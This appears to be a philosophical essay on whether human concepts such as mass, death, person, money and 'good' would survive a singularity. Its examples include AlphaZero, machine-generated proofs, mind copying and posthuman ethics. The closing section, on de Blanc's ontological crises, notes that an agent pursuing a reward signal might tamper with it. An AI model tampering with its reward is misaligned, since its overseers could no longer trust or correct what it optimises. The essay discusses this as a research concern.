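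Agreement between language models and people is weak evidence that the world itself leads learners to our concepts, because the models learned from what people wrote. AlphaZero is a fairer test because it learned chess without human games, and it developed many human concepts as well as some of its own. To estimate the proportions, Schut and colleagues ran human games and AlphaZero's games through its network and counted the independent patterns of activity that each set produced. In one late layer, they counted 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of concepts, and they would miss human ideas that aren't useful to the network. Still, they suggest some overlap between human concepts and AlphaZero's, which we would expect because both play by the same rules.

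### Proofs written by machines

In mathematics, people can confirm that a machine's idea is correct before they understand it. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could solve it in much less than *n*² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, gives a method that needs only about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described another case in his November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had found a way to compute the cheapest connections for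 a network, without random choices, in time proportional to the network's size. The problem had been open for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

To simplify a proof, a mathematician has to see which steps it needs, and to strengthen it she has to see where the argument could prove more. So in both cases people seem to have come to understand ideas that a machine had found. If so, they were like Mark Twain in Vinge's comparison, who could have understood an explanation of the modern world, rather than the goldfish, which could not.

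A proof can be new without containing a new concept, just as the queen sacrifice combined old ideas. If it does introduce a concept, the author must define it. Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, accepts a new term only if it is defined exactly using terms Lean already has. Existing mathematics can therefore express every concept in a Lean proof, though the full definition might be far too long for anyone to read. This would be true even if the machine's thinking were thoroughly alien, since a finished proof need not include the ideas that led to it.

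These two papers may not be typical, because we hear about people simplifying a machine's proof only when they succeed. A proof that nobody could simplify might exist only as a file that a computer has checked. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's computer proof that four colors are enough for any map, announced in 1976, caused a long controversy. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that few mathematicians had really doubted the result, and that they mainly wanted to understand why it was true. If machines produce hard proofs faster than people can understand them, mathematicians could know that thousands of theorems are true without anyone knowing why, though they would still understand the statements of most of them.

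A more capable machine might find ideas that are harder to follow, but it might also explain them better. Alman, Khanna and their colleagues simplified the machines' proofs themselves. If a machine did the simplifying, people would only have to follow the simplified proofs, but nobody knows how much they could understand that way.

Chess and mathematics also make it unusually easy to tell whether someone has learned. A grandmaster can compare her move with AlphaZero's, and a mathematician can have a computer check each step. There is no similar check for most of what a superintelligence might try to tell us. In Cappelen and Dever's community, the residents could try to remove whatever made the machine's light flash and see whether people began to live longer, but that might work years before anyone could say what they had removed.

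## How a concept stops applying, and how it is repaired

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas learned new concepts without losing their old ones. But concepts do sometimes fail, and history shows several ways this can happen. People may discover that a concept refers to nothing, or that it covers two things they had thought were one. Features that had always occurred together may begin to occur apart. People may also stop doing whatever gave the concept its use. These failures differ in severity and need different repairs, so it helps to consider one concept and one kind of failure at a time.

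### Nothing answers to the concept

Phlogiston is the usual example of a concept that turned out not to apply to anything. On the philosopher Stathis Psillos's account, which Hao discusses in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, a scientific term refers to a thing only if the thing plays the causal role that scientists gave it. Phlogiston was supposed to leave burning wood, but oxygen joins it, so on this account "phlogiston" didn't refer to oxygen. If the word had meant "whatever causes combustion", the chemists who believed in phlogiston would have been talking about oxygen all along and merely had false beliefs about it.

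Some phlogiston terms did refer to something real. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged five or six times better than common air for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air", thinking that air without phlogiston had more room to absorb it. Taken literally, the name fits all air, since none contains phlogiston. But Hao argues that Priestley was referring to oxygen when he pointed to his jar, because he had isolated the gas by a method that still works.

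In *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, Schurz (2011) argues more generally that if an old theory and its successor both succeed in the same area, then under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the old theory's success correspond to expressions in the new one. For example, phlogiston chemists correctly thought that burning and rusting were the same kind of process, which chemists now call oxidation. Although phlogiston is the standard example of an empty concept, chemists who gave it up kept "burn", "rust" and "metal" and some of the old beliefs about them.

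A superintelligence might discover that one of our present concepts is empty too. The singularity would not have caused that failure, because the concept would have been empty all along.

### One concept covers two things

In Newtonian physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy*, an object's mass changes only if something adds a part to it or removes one. Multiplying the mass by the velocity gives the object's momentum. Einstein's theory of relativity has no single quantity that does both jobs. An object's "proper mass", *m*, is the same however fast it moves. Its "relativistic mass" increases with its speed *v*:

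relativistic mass = m/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. Relativistic mass multiplied by velocity gives the momentum. An object with a rest mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms when it moves at 60% of the speed of light. For a 100-kilogram passenger on a jet, the two masses differ by only about 35 billionths of a gram, which is why nobody before Einstein had needed to distinguish them.

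In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field considered whether Newton's followers had meant proper mass or relativistic mass by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary in *Reference* (1998), he concluded that no fact settles the matter and that their word partially referred to both. On Field's proposal, a Newtonian's statement about mass was true if it is true of both quantities and false if it is false of both. "The moon has more mass than an apple" therefore remains true. "Mass does not depend on speed" is true of proper mass but false of relativistic mass, so it was neither true nor false.

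Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, thinks the word "mass" kept the same referent from Newton to Einstein. He compares finding the referent to counting the coins in a bag by weighing them. If each coin weighs about five grams and together they weigh 51, there are ten coins, because a bag can't hold 10.2. Norton thinks there are likewise few things in nature that "mass" could refer to, so a theory can be somewhat wrong about mass and still be about it. Newton's and Einstein's theories give the moon the same mass, up to tiny errors, when it moves slowly.

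This is a good reason to think that Newton was talking about something real, but it doesn't help us choose between proper and relativistic mass, because the two also agree at low speeds. Norton could reply that relativistic mass is just energy divided by *c*², which leaves only one real candidate. Physicists have largely come to talk that way. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reported that they had been using relativistic mass less and less for about fifteen years, and that those who preferred proper mass simply called it "mass", so one half of the split concept kept the old name.

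### Features that always came together separate

Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose whole brain had stopped working also stopped breathing, and the heart stopped within minutes. Doctors could treat any of these as a sign of death because the others would soon follow. *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr, 2023) describes how, by the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients breathing indefinitely after severe brain injuries. These patients had no significant brain activity, and it was unclear whether to call them dead, whether surgeons could take their organs, or whether a doctor who switched off the ventilator would be killing them. More tests could not have settled these questions, because people already knew what was happening in the patients' bodies.

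The French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described such patients in 1959. In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School under the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher proposed to count the permanent loss of brain function as death. The patient had to be unresponsive even to pain, have no reflexes, and take no breath for three minutes with the ventilator off. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the result. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

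The committee gave two reasons for changing the definition. Keeping these patients on ventilators burdened families and hospitals, and the old definition caused controversy over organs for transplants. Both reasons came from what people needed the concept for, rather than from a discovery about what death is.

Hopster and Löhr write that the new concept of brain death resolved the ambiguity, so that people could go on using "alive" and "dead" as before, but it didn't do so everywhere. In December 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds. She was legally dead in California but alive in New Jersey until 2018, when New Jersey issued a second death certificate. But most deaths still show all the old signs, so no one has to choose between them.

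### The practice that gave the concept its use disappears

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear described what happened to the concepts of the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains who lived by hunting buffalo and fought their neighbors, especially the Sioux. A Crow warrior could plant his "coup-stick" in the ground during a battle to declare that he would not retreat beyond it. Striking an armed enemy with the stick was among the highest honors. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, the Crow lived on a reservation and the United States government had forbidden war between tribes. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but this no longer counted as planting a coup-stick, because there was no battle in which to make a stand.

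The Crow chief Plenty Coups told his biographer, Frank Linderman, that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". Lear suggests this may have been almost literally true. The Crow had understood what they did in terms of hunting and war, even when it was cooking a meal for someone about to fight. Once hunting and war ended, nothing could count as the kind of event that had made up a Crow life.

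Plenty Coups went on to tell Linderman, "You saw what happened to us when the buffalo went away." So he may only have meant that his people were in despair. Lear grants that he can't know what Plenty Coups meant, and offers his own reading as a possibility. The historian Frederick Hoxie has described an active political life on the reservation, and Plenty Coups went to Washington to defend Crow land, for which he needed concepts such as "land", "treaty" and "theft" as much as ever.

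Even counting coup was revived once, in Germany during the Second World War. A Crow soldier named Joseph Medicine Crow touched a living enemy, took the man's weapon, led a successful war party and stole horses from the SS. Those were the four deeds required of a war chief, and the elders recognized him as one. A concept that people can revive after sixty years was out of use rather than meaningless, even if, as Lear could answer, a soldier in the American army was not defending the Crow way of life.

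A singularity could make the concept of a career stop applying, as the reservation did with planting a coup-stick. If nobody needed human work, a woman could still put on a suit and sit at a desk every morning, but nobody could promote her. Like Plenty Coups, she would be able to explain exactly what she had lost.

### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Since about 2020, a group of philosophers based mainly in the Netherlands has studied how technology disrupts concepts. They define conceptual disruption as a change that leaves people unsure how or whether a concept applies. Hopster and Löhr distinguish three forms.

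A conceptual gap occurs when people have no suitable concept for something new. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) gives the example of taking a baby out of an artificial womb after forty weeks, which we might call a birth although nobody gives birth.

In an overlap, rival concepts or versions of one concept seem to fit the same case. Suppose a robot says and does everything that a loving partner would. The robot loves its owner if love is a matter of behavior, but probably doesn't if love requires certain feelings and intentions. Hopster and Löhr expect companies that sell such robots to favor the behavioral version.

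In a misalignment, people apply a concept easily, but doing so works against their own aims. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and described AI labs as racing to build "digital minds". Critics replied that this language treats the systems as agents and so draws attention away from the companies that build them, which should be accountable. The worry is reasonable, but people can call something an agent and still hold someone else responsible for it. For example, a dog acts on its own, but its owner is liable if it bites someone. The law does this through "strict liability", which makes someone responsible without proof of intent or negligence. *Conceptualising conceptual resilience* (Marchiori and Sta. Maria, 2026) describes strict liability as a later addition to the concept of liability, and lawyers are now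 considering it for AI.

The categories can be hard to tell apart. Hopster and Löhr class the case of the ventilator patients as a gap, because doctors had no concept for their condition. Marchiori and Sta. Maria say that "life" and "death" first came into conflict, and that a gap appeared later. Hopster and colleagues accept that people may disagree about which form a case takes. Disruption also depends on what people believed beforehand. A robot that seems half alive is less puzzling in a community that already thinks objects have wills.

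### Repairing a concept

"Conceptual engineering" means deliberately changing concepts. The main choices are to replace a concept (as chemists replaced phlogiston with oxygen), split it (as physicists split the concept of mass), narrow it, or keep it as it is.

Astronomers narrowed the definition of "planet" in 2006. People had long assumed that there were only a few planets, but around 2000 new instruments revealed many objects like Pluto beyond Neptune. Astronomers could accept hundreds of planets or change the definition. The International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must have cleared other objects from the neighborhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto.

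Keeping a concept unchanged can also take effort. Someone who thinks love requires feelings might argue for keeping that requirement because a robot company would like to loosen it.

Hopster and Löhr think that when people change their concepts because of technology, they are usually just trying to keep them working, although philosophers often describe conceptual engineering as improving our concepts. For example, "brain death" solved a problem that ventilators had created in the 1960s, but it was no improvement on the concepts of 1940, when no patient needed it.

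The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that giving a word a new definition changes the subject. Anyone who wanted to know whether Pluto was a planet in the old sense learned nothing from the vote on the new definition. Hopster and colleagues accept this, but reply that the new subject was a better one for astronomers to discuss. That reply works for planets, but it is less comforting for someone who asks whether she will survive being copied, because she wants to know whether she will survive in the sense the word has now.

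Another objection, made in *Conceptual economics contra conceptual engineering* (2026), is that communities sustain their concepts by constantly using, disputing and policing them, and that no one can redesign a concept from outside this process. The reaction to the ruling on Pluto fits this view. In 2009 the Senate of Illinois, where Pluto's discoverer was born, passed a resolution restoring Pluto to full planetary status. Still, the astronomers' definition is now in most textbooks, so a small group can sometimes change how people use a word if they already defer to that group.

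People also can't repair one concept without affecting others. Löhr (2023), in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, argues that we should look for change in networks of related concepts, not in each concept separately. If we say that robots can love, we must either credit them with intentions or stop thinking that love requires them. Such adjustments take time. Nine years passed between the French description of the ventilator patients and the Harvard report, and another thirteen before American lawyers and doctors agreed on a model law. If a singularity produced new cases every few months, people might have to use many half-repaired concepts at once.

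### A mind copied 1,000 times

Suppose the tenant now lives as a program on a computer. The computer stops her program and starts 1,000 exact copies, each of which remembers signing the lease.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit tested the concept "same person" by imagining that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Two people wake up, both with his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, Parfit would have survived as that person, and it seems odd that he should die because the other worked too. But he can't be identical to both people, because then they would be identical to each other, and they aren't, since one can be asleep while the other is writing a letter.

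Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. A person today is normally continuous with exactly one person tomorrow, so nobody has to distinguish continuity from identity. Copying separates the two, just as the features of death, which also used to occur together, have separated. The tenant is continuous with all 1,000 copies but identical to at most one, and nothing favors any of them over the rest.

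David Lewis argued in 1976 that if a person later divides in two, there were two people all along, who shared a body until the split. By this reasoning, if someone signs a lease and a machine later divides them into 1,000 people, then 1,000 people signed it. This is consistent, but it makes the number of people who signed depend on what happened afterward. Kathleen Wilkes objected in *Real People* (1988) that such imaginary cases prove little, because we don't know what else about the world would have to be different. Her objection would lose its force once copying people became routine, because the cases would no longer be imaginary.

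Much of the concept of "the same person" would survive. Copy 412 is the same person on Wednesday as she was on Tuesday. She can introduce herself, own things and regret what she said the day before.

**One person, one vote.** Suppose the tenant's candidate loses a city election by 50,300 votes to 49,700. If each of her copies had also voted for him, he would have had 50,699 votes and won. The rule gives everyone an equal say and prevents people from getting themselves extra votes, but it can't do both when people can be copied.

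Parents also add voters, but this takes about eighteen years, and their children may disagree with them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that digital minds could reproduce so fast that centuries' worth of human population change could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. A city could make new copies wait eighteen years to vote, or divide the tenant's one vote among them. Dividing it seems fair on Monday afternoon, but not thirty years later, when the copies have different jobs, friends and opinions. The concepts "vote", "count" and "majority" would still apply whatever the city decided.

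**Promise.** On Sunday the tenant promised to repay a friend $100, to keep a secret and to spend every evening with her husband. All 1,000 copies remember making these promises. If each owed the full $100, the friend would make a profit of $99,900. The law already handles this problem through "joint and several liability", which lets a lender demand the whole sum from any one of several borrowers but collect it only once. Each copy can also keep the secret. But the promise to her husband breaks down, because he expected one companion and its terms don't determine which copy should come home or whether they all should.

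Murder ordinarily ends the victim's experiences and leaves nobody with her memories and plans. Suppose 1,000 copies of a person start running at noon, and a vandal deletes one of them a second later. The other 999 have everything she had except that second. If he deletes her twenty years later, he destroys twenty years of memories and perhaps a marriage that no other copy shared. On Parfit's view, the loss grows as the copies diverge, so there is no particular moment when deletion becomes murder. Legislators could count every running copy as a possible victim, or create a lesser offense for deleting very recent ones. If the vandal deleted all 1,000 copies and every backup, the word "murder" would fit as well as it does now. How bad the other cases would be depends on what makes a life valuable.

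Vinge suggested in 1993 that rules might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Copies that shared every thought as it occurred would then count as one person, and as many if someone cut the links. This might help with promises, because linked copies could act together, but it would help less with elections, because the copies could disconnect just before the vote and count as separate voters.

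### Which concepts depend most on facts about humans

The copies make it hard to apply the concept "person", but not "1,000". This suggests ranking concepts by how much their ordinary use relies on facts about humans that technology could change. The table starts with those that seem to rely on such facts least.

| Concept | What its ordinary use relies on | What could disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Some things are distinct enough to count | Things with no definite boundaries |
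| Cause | Changing one thing makes a difference to another | A world without such regular connections |
| Agent | Some things pursue goals | Minds whose goals never last |
| Belief | Lasting states guide what a thing does | Minds that constantly rewrite themselves |
| Work | People have to do things to get what they need | Machines that do everything |
| Money | Goods are scarce and have different owners | Abundance, or a single owner |
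| Death | A life ends once and for good | Backups and restarts |
| Person | Each body has one mind, and minds don't divide | Copying and merging |

One objection is that people have had to revise basic concepts too. Before 1905, it seemed certain that two distant events either happened at the same time or did not. Einstein showed that whether they did depends on how the observer is moving. Hao notes that physicists once took electrons to be countable and to have definite positions, but that in relativistic quantum theory they are not strictly countable. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that advanced physics had no use for causes, because they don't appear in its equations. None of this had anything to do with human nature. A superintelligence that did a great deal of physics might therefore force revisions to concepts at the top of the table as well as the bottom.

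But revisions that come from physics usually leave everyday uses alone, because a new theory has to account for whatever the old one got right. Newton's concept of mass is still almost exactly right for a passenger on a jet, two friends can still agree to meet at noon, and a farmer can still count her sheep and find out what is killing them. Copying minds would change the everyday cases themselves. If a tenant became 1,000 copies, for example, counting them as one tenant would not be even approximately the same as counting them as 1,000.

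The ranking is also less reliable in the middle, because a concept that depends heavily on human institutions can outlast one that seems more basic. Trading programs already buy and sell for money, and simple ones probably have no beliefs. If a singularity left only such programs, "money" would apply and "belief" might not, although "belief" is higher in the table. Money has also survived the change from silver coins to bank records, because people recognize it by what it does. Marchiori and Sta. Maria call a concept resilient if it keeps serving its function under pressure, whether it stays fixed or adapts. They discuss Björn Lundgren's proposal that more abstract definitions resist disruption better. Defining information security as "appropriate access", for example, leaves room for new technology and threats. "Money" is abstract in this way, while "death" is more closely tied to how bodies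 work.

If nothing has challenged a concept, its long survival is little evidence of resilience. Marchiori and Sta. Maria compare such a concept to a building that has never collapsed because it stands where there are no earthquakes. Their example is "prime number", a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A better reason than its record to expect this concept to survive is that its definition involves only numbers and division, so a change in minds, bodies or institutions would not stop 7 from being prime.

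## Whether moral concepts would still apply

"Right", "wrong" and "good" depend on many more facts about people than "prime number" does. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He argued that this frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" that communicate through narrow channels such as speech. Minds that copied and merged parts of themselves would be neither isolated nor immutable. He still expected "certain notions of ethics" to apply, but he didn't say which.

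Some wrongs do depend on limited communication between minds. A seller can lie about a car's brakes only because the buyer can't look into the seller's mind. If each could read the other's thoughts, neither could lie, and "honest" would no longer distinguish one seller from another. Other moral practices depend on minds staying the same over time. A court imprisons a thief on the assumption that the person serving the sentence is the one who stole. Vinge thought a very long life would strain this assumption. A mind that didn't grow would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that did grow could have with the mind it had once been.

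The concept of cruelty would still apply to a merged mind with no fixed boundaries. If such a mind tortured an unaltered human for fun, the victim would still be one person in pain, and the torture would still be wrong.

### What moral theories assume about minds

Classical utilitarians, following Jeremy Bentham, judge actions by the balance of pleasure over suffering they produce, regardless of who feels them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that this ignores the distinction between persons, because it can justify greatly harming one person for small gains to many others. Within a single life such trades are often sensible, as when someone has a tooth pulled to avoid months of toothache. If several minds merged into one, Rawls's objection would not apply to trades inside it. Some earlier ethical thought already did without separate selves. In the eighth century the Buddhist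 philosopher Śāntideva argued that suffering has no owner, and that people should prevent it simply because it is suffering.

Utilitarians don't need Vinge's isolated minds, but they do need feelings they can count. If two linked minds share a headache, a utilitarian has to decide whether to count one headache or two. If posthumans were guided by states that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, a utilitarian could correctly say that their lives contained no pleasure or suffering, but this would tell us very little about how those lives were going.

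Theories of rights and personal autonomy assume more about the beings they apply to. In a passage that Roden quotes, Rawls described autonomy as the capacity "to form, to revise, and rationally to pursue a conception of the good". A person with this capacity has a right to refuse an operation even if it would help others, because the body is hers. If memories and desires constantly passed between minds, it would be hard to say whose consent was needed to operate on one of those minds. Roden also considers the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's examples of swarms and interstellar gas clouds that might have experiences without any sense of being someone. Such a being might not see itself as having a life that could go well or badly, in which case a right to autonomy would have no plan of life to protect.

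The law could partly solve this problem by giving a shifting cluster of minds the same standing as a company, which can own land, make contracts and sue even though its members change and it feels nothing. But companies have rights mainly for the sake of the people involved in them, and it might be unclear who those were in a cluster. Vinge's reason therefore threatens rights and promises more than it threatens the idea that suffering is bad.

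### The posthuman impasse

Even if a moral theory survived, people would have to apply it to lives they might not understand. Roden thinks anyone whose technology could lead to posthumans has a duty to work out whether the results would be good or bad. He sees an impasse because posthumans might have experiences so unlike ours that no human could tell whether their lives were worth living, but considering only the effects on humans would be irresponsible when so much is at stake.

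Roden illustrates this with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for anyone with a human stream of consciousness to keep up, and dismantle inhabited planets for more productive uses. Stross can make this future dreadful, but people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them how to judge what they saw. Roden adds that we can't assume a world with posthumans but no humans would be worse than one with humans but no posthumans.

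Roden rejects judging posthumans by what they had lost, because this method assumes that humans have an essence, which he denies. If the capacity for moral choice were essential to being human, for example, then losing it would be one way to become posthuman, and that would seem plainly a loss. Judging posthumans only by their losses would also leave out whatever they had gained.

Roden's solution is to make or become posthumans and evaluate them afterward. The obvious objection comes from the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something that might cause great harm. Some posthumans could be very bad for humans. If nobody can know what posthumans will be like until they exist, nobody can show in advance that making them is safe, so the principle seems to forbid making them.

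Roden replies that a principle strict enough to forbid every uncertain technology would also forbid giving up technology, since that has uncertain effects too. A more reasonable version would restrict a technology only if there is some evidence that it is dangerous. But he thinks this evidence won't be available until a technology is on the verge of producing posthumans. He concludes that even cautious people may work toward that point, and that trying to make posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

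The last step doesn't follow. If evidence of danger appears when people are on the verge of making posthumans, they can go that far, look, and stop. If it appears only once posthumans exist, people on the verge still won't know whether to continue. A duty to evaluate what we make also gives us no reason to make it. An engineer who must inspect every bridge she builds has no duty to build bridges just to inspect them. Roden argues more convincingly that nobody can tell which research will lead to posthumans, so people may not be able to avoid making them just by deciding not to. This is a reason to monitor many kinds of research, but not to try to make posthumans.

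### Judging a life before living it

Some philosophers think that ordinary people already face a smaller version of Roden's problem. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally decide to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If a new job has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −5, its expected value is

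0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

Paul argues that a childless person can't estimate how much she would value being a parent. Paul compares her to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can't know what seeing red is like until she sees it, so she can't know beforehand whether it will delight or frighten her. Parenthood may also replace a person's central preferences. Even if the childless person could estimate the values, she would have to decide whether to use her current preferences or the ones she would have as a parent. Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it both teaches someone what it is like and replaces her central preferences.

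Nicholas Agar makes a related case against radical enhancement, which he defines as improving important abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (quoted in Blackford 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). He illustrates the danger with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, according to a review of his *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the film, people taken over by aliens keep their memories but lose the capacity for love and ambition, and then feel that life is much better. On Agar's view, a radically enhanced person might likewise be glad of a choice that was bad by the values she held when she made it.

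In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) says that, given his own values, becoming a posthuman would be imprudent for him, just as becoming a chimpanzee would be. He doesn't think posthumans would be worse than humans, but he thinks many of the things people care about most depend on human-level abilities. For example, people value Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings. When the philosopher John Danaher asked whether a gradual change would avoid the problem, Agar answered that people have reason to prevent dementia even when it comes on slowly.

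Paul thinks we can't use our present values to work out the value of a transformed life, while Agar thinks those values already give us reason to refuse one.

Agar's position depends on present values deserving this authority. He accepts that children should defer to the adults they will become, because they expect to grow up, but thinks that adults who don't expect to be enhanced need not defer to a posthuman. This doesn't help someone who is still deciding, since what she expects depends on what she decides. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also points out that Southern segregationists correctly saw racial integration as a threat to their fundamental values, but those values weren't worth keeping.

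The most direct reply to Paul is that we can ask people who have had the experience. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) imagines a box that has given everyone who opened it an amazing experience, unlike anything they had expected. They all seem to be living more fulfilling lives. Harman argues that someone who can't imagine what is in the box could still rationally open it. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) also argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like.

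Harman warns that being glad about an outcome doesn't show that it made your life better. A mother may reasonably be glad that her child exists, because she loves the child, even if her life would have gone better without children. Harman thinks that asking people for their reasons can often reveal whether they are making this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes another difficulty, which Sarah Moss raised. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have one can't rely on the first figure. Similarly, the first volunteers for radical enhancement would probably be unusual people, so their reports might be a poor guide for everyone else.

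The volunteers would have no reports to rely on. Blackford notes that medical students and expectant parents can learn from those who went before them, but nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so he recommends going step by step. Even later, a report from someone like the body snatchers would be of little use. Someone who had been enhanced and then changed back would be a better witness, provided she could still remember and understand what it had been like.

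Paul has another answer to the argument from testimony. *Transformative Experience* describes someone whose friends have all become vampires. They say it is fabulous, but they can't explain what it is like to anyone who isn't one. If she joins them on their word alone, she is acting on their values instead of her own. This matters to a person who wants her choice to express who she is, but it matters less to a government deciding whether to permit a treatment, which has to rely on other people's reports anyway.

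In her 2014 book, Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like and who they will become. Blackford similarly points out that our present values can include openness to changing them. For example, children often want to grow up, though they have some idea that they will come to care about different things.

A taste for discovery isn't enough to choose which discoveries to make, since going blind would also be a discovery. People can be more selective if they can describe the change. A jealous man can want to become less jealous without knowing how it will feel, because he knows the harm jealousy has done him. He has no similar basis for wanting a change that nobody can describe. Higher-order preferences are therefore a better guide to moderate enhancements than to the most alien ones.

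Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the preferences of a person's present and future selves. Suppose a woman now values becoming posthuman at −10, but afterward would value it at 30. With equal weights the average is 10, so she should go ahead. If her present self gets more than three quarters of the weight, the average falls below zero and she should refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul's objections that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people and assumes we can compare the selves' scores. The second problem would be severe with posthumans. If her later 30 were worth only 3 on her present scale, equal weights would give −3.5 and reverse the decision.

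In all these cases, "better" and "worse" still apply to the changed life, and the difficulty is finding out which it would be or deciding whose standards to use. A deeper difficulty would arise if posthumans used a different concept where we use "good".

### Beings guided by a different "good"

In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Matti Eklund (2020) imagines a community whose language is much like English. Its members use "ought" as we do, to settle what to do and to criticize those who don't do it. Eklund calls this part of a word's use its "normative role". But their word is true of different actions than ours is. Philosophers write it as "ought*" to avoid confusion.

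Suppose posthumans have a word, "ought*", that applies to any action that makes matter more intricately organized. They correctly conclude that they ought* to turn a forest full of animals into a machine. We conclude that they ought not to, and suppose we are correct too. Neither side is mistaken about the animals, the machine, or what its own word applies to.

We could still say truly, in our language, that the posthumans are acting wrongly, because our concept of wrongness applies to their actions whether or not they use it. But they could say, equally truly, that we act wrongly* when we protect the forest. If we tell them that they have a reason to care about what they ought to do, they can reply that we have a reason* to care about what we ought* to do. McPherson makes the same point in a review of Eklund's 2017 book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, using a "Bad Guy" who does terrible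 things that his own community's concepts recommend, and who can answer each of our criticisms of him with a matching criticism of us.

A natural response is that it matters what we ought to do, whatever other words there might be. Eklund agrees that some alternative words cast no doubt on this. For example, he defines "ought+" as applying to whatever a person ought to do, except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. "Ought*" is more troubling because it has the same role in the posthumans' lives that "ought" has in ours.

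If a word's normative role determined what it referred to, the example would be impossible. "Ought" and "ought*" would refer to the same actions, so either we or the posthumans would be mistaken about the forest. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, finds it mysterious how a role in guiding action could determine reference. He also thinks the problem could return in another form. Some beings might guide their lives by a system of concepts with no counterpart of "ought", and we could still wonder which system to use.

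We might instead claim that our concepts are privileged. Eklund replies with a dilemma. If "privileged" means something like "the ones we ought to use", the posthumans can say that theirs are privileged*. If it means something purely descriptive, such as "simplest", learning that our concepts are privileged doesn't tell us whether to use them. One version of the claim is that our words pick out genuinely normative properties. Eklund rejects this version in a single paragraph of the book, which McPherson thinks is too quick.

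Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes instead of describing facts. They can easily explain why we and the posthumans are in conflict, since one side wants the forest and the other wants the machine. But Eklund argues that expressivism offers no new way to show that one side's concepts are the right ones. He suspects that there may be nothing to find out beyond the facts about what people ought to do and the facts about what they ought* to do.

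This is a serious problem for people who believe that reality itself favors some ways of acting, whom Eklund calls "ardent realists". It would also disappoint anyone who hopes that a sufficiently intelligent mind must come to share our morality, because a superintelligence could know every moral truth we know and be guided by other truths instead. But it doesn't show that our moral concepts would stop applying, since anyone who wanted to save the forest could still give a true reason for doing so.

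### Goals that mention things that don't exist

A mind's goal might also stop making sense when the mind learns more about the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an "ontological crisis". An artificial agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, which the paper calls an ontology, and its programmers may define its goal in terms of that model. Suppose they define a room's temperature by the movement of atoms and tell the agent to keep it steady. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer defined.

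Programmers could avoid the problem by making the agent pursue a reward signal, since the agent's inputs stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about what happens in the world, and an agent that pursued only the signal might tamper with it. He instead proposes translating the agent's goal to fit its new model.

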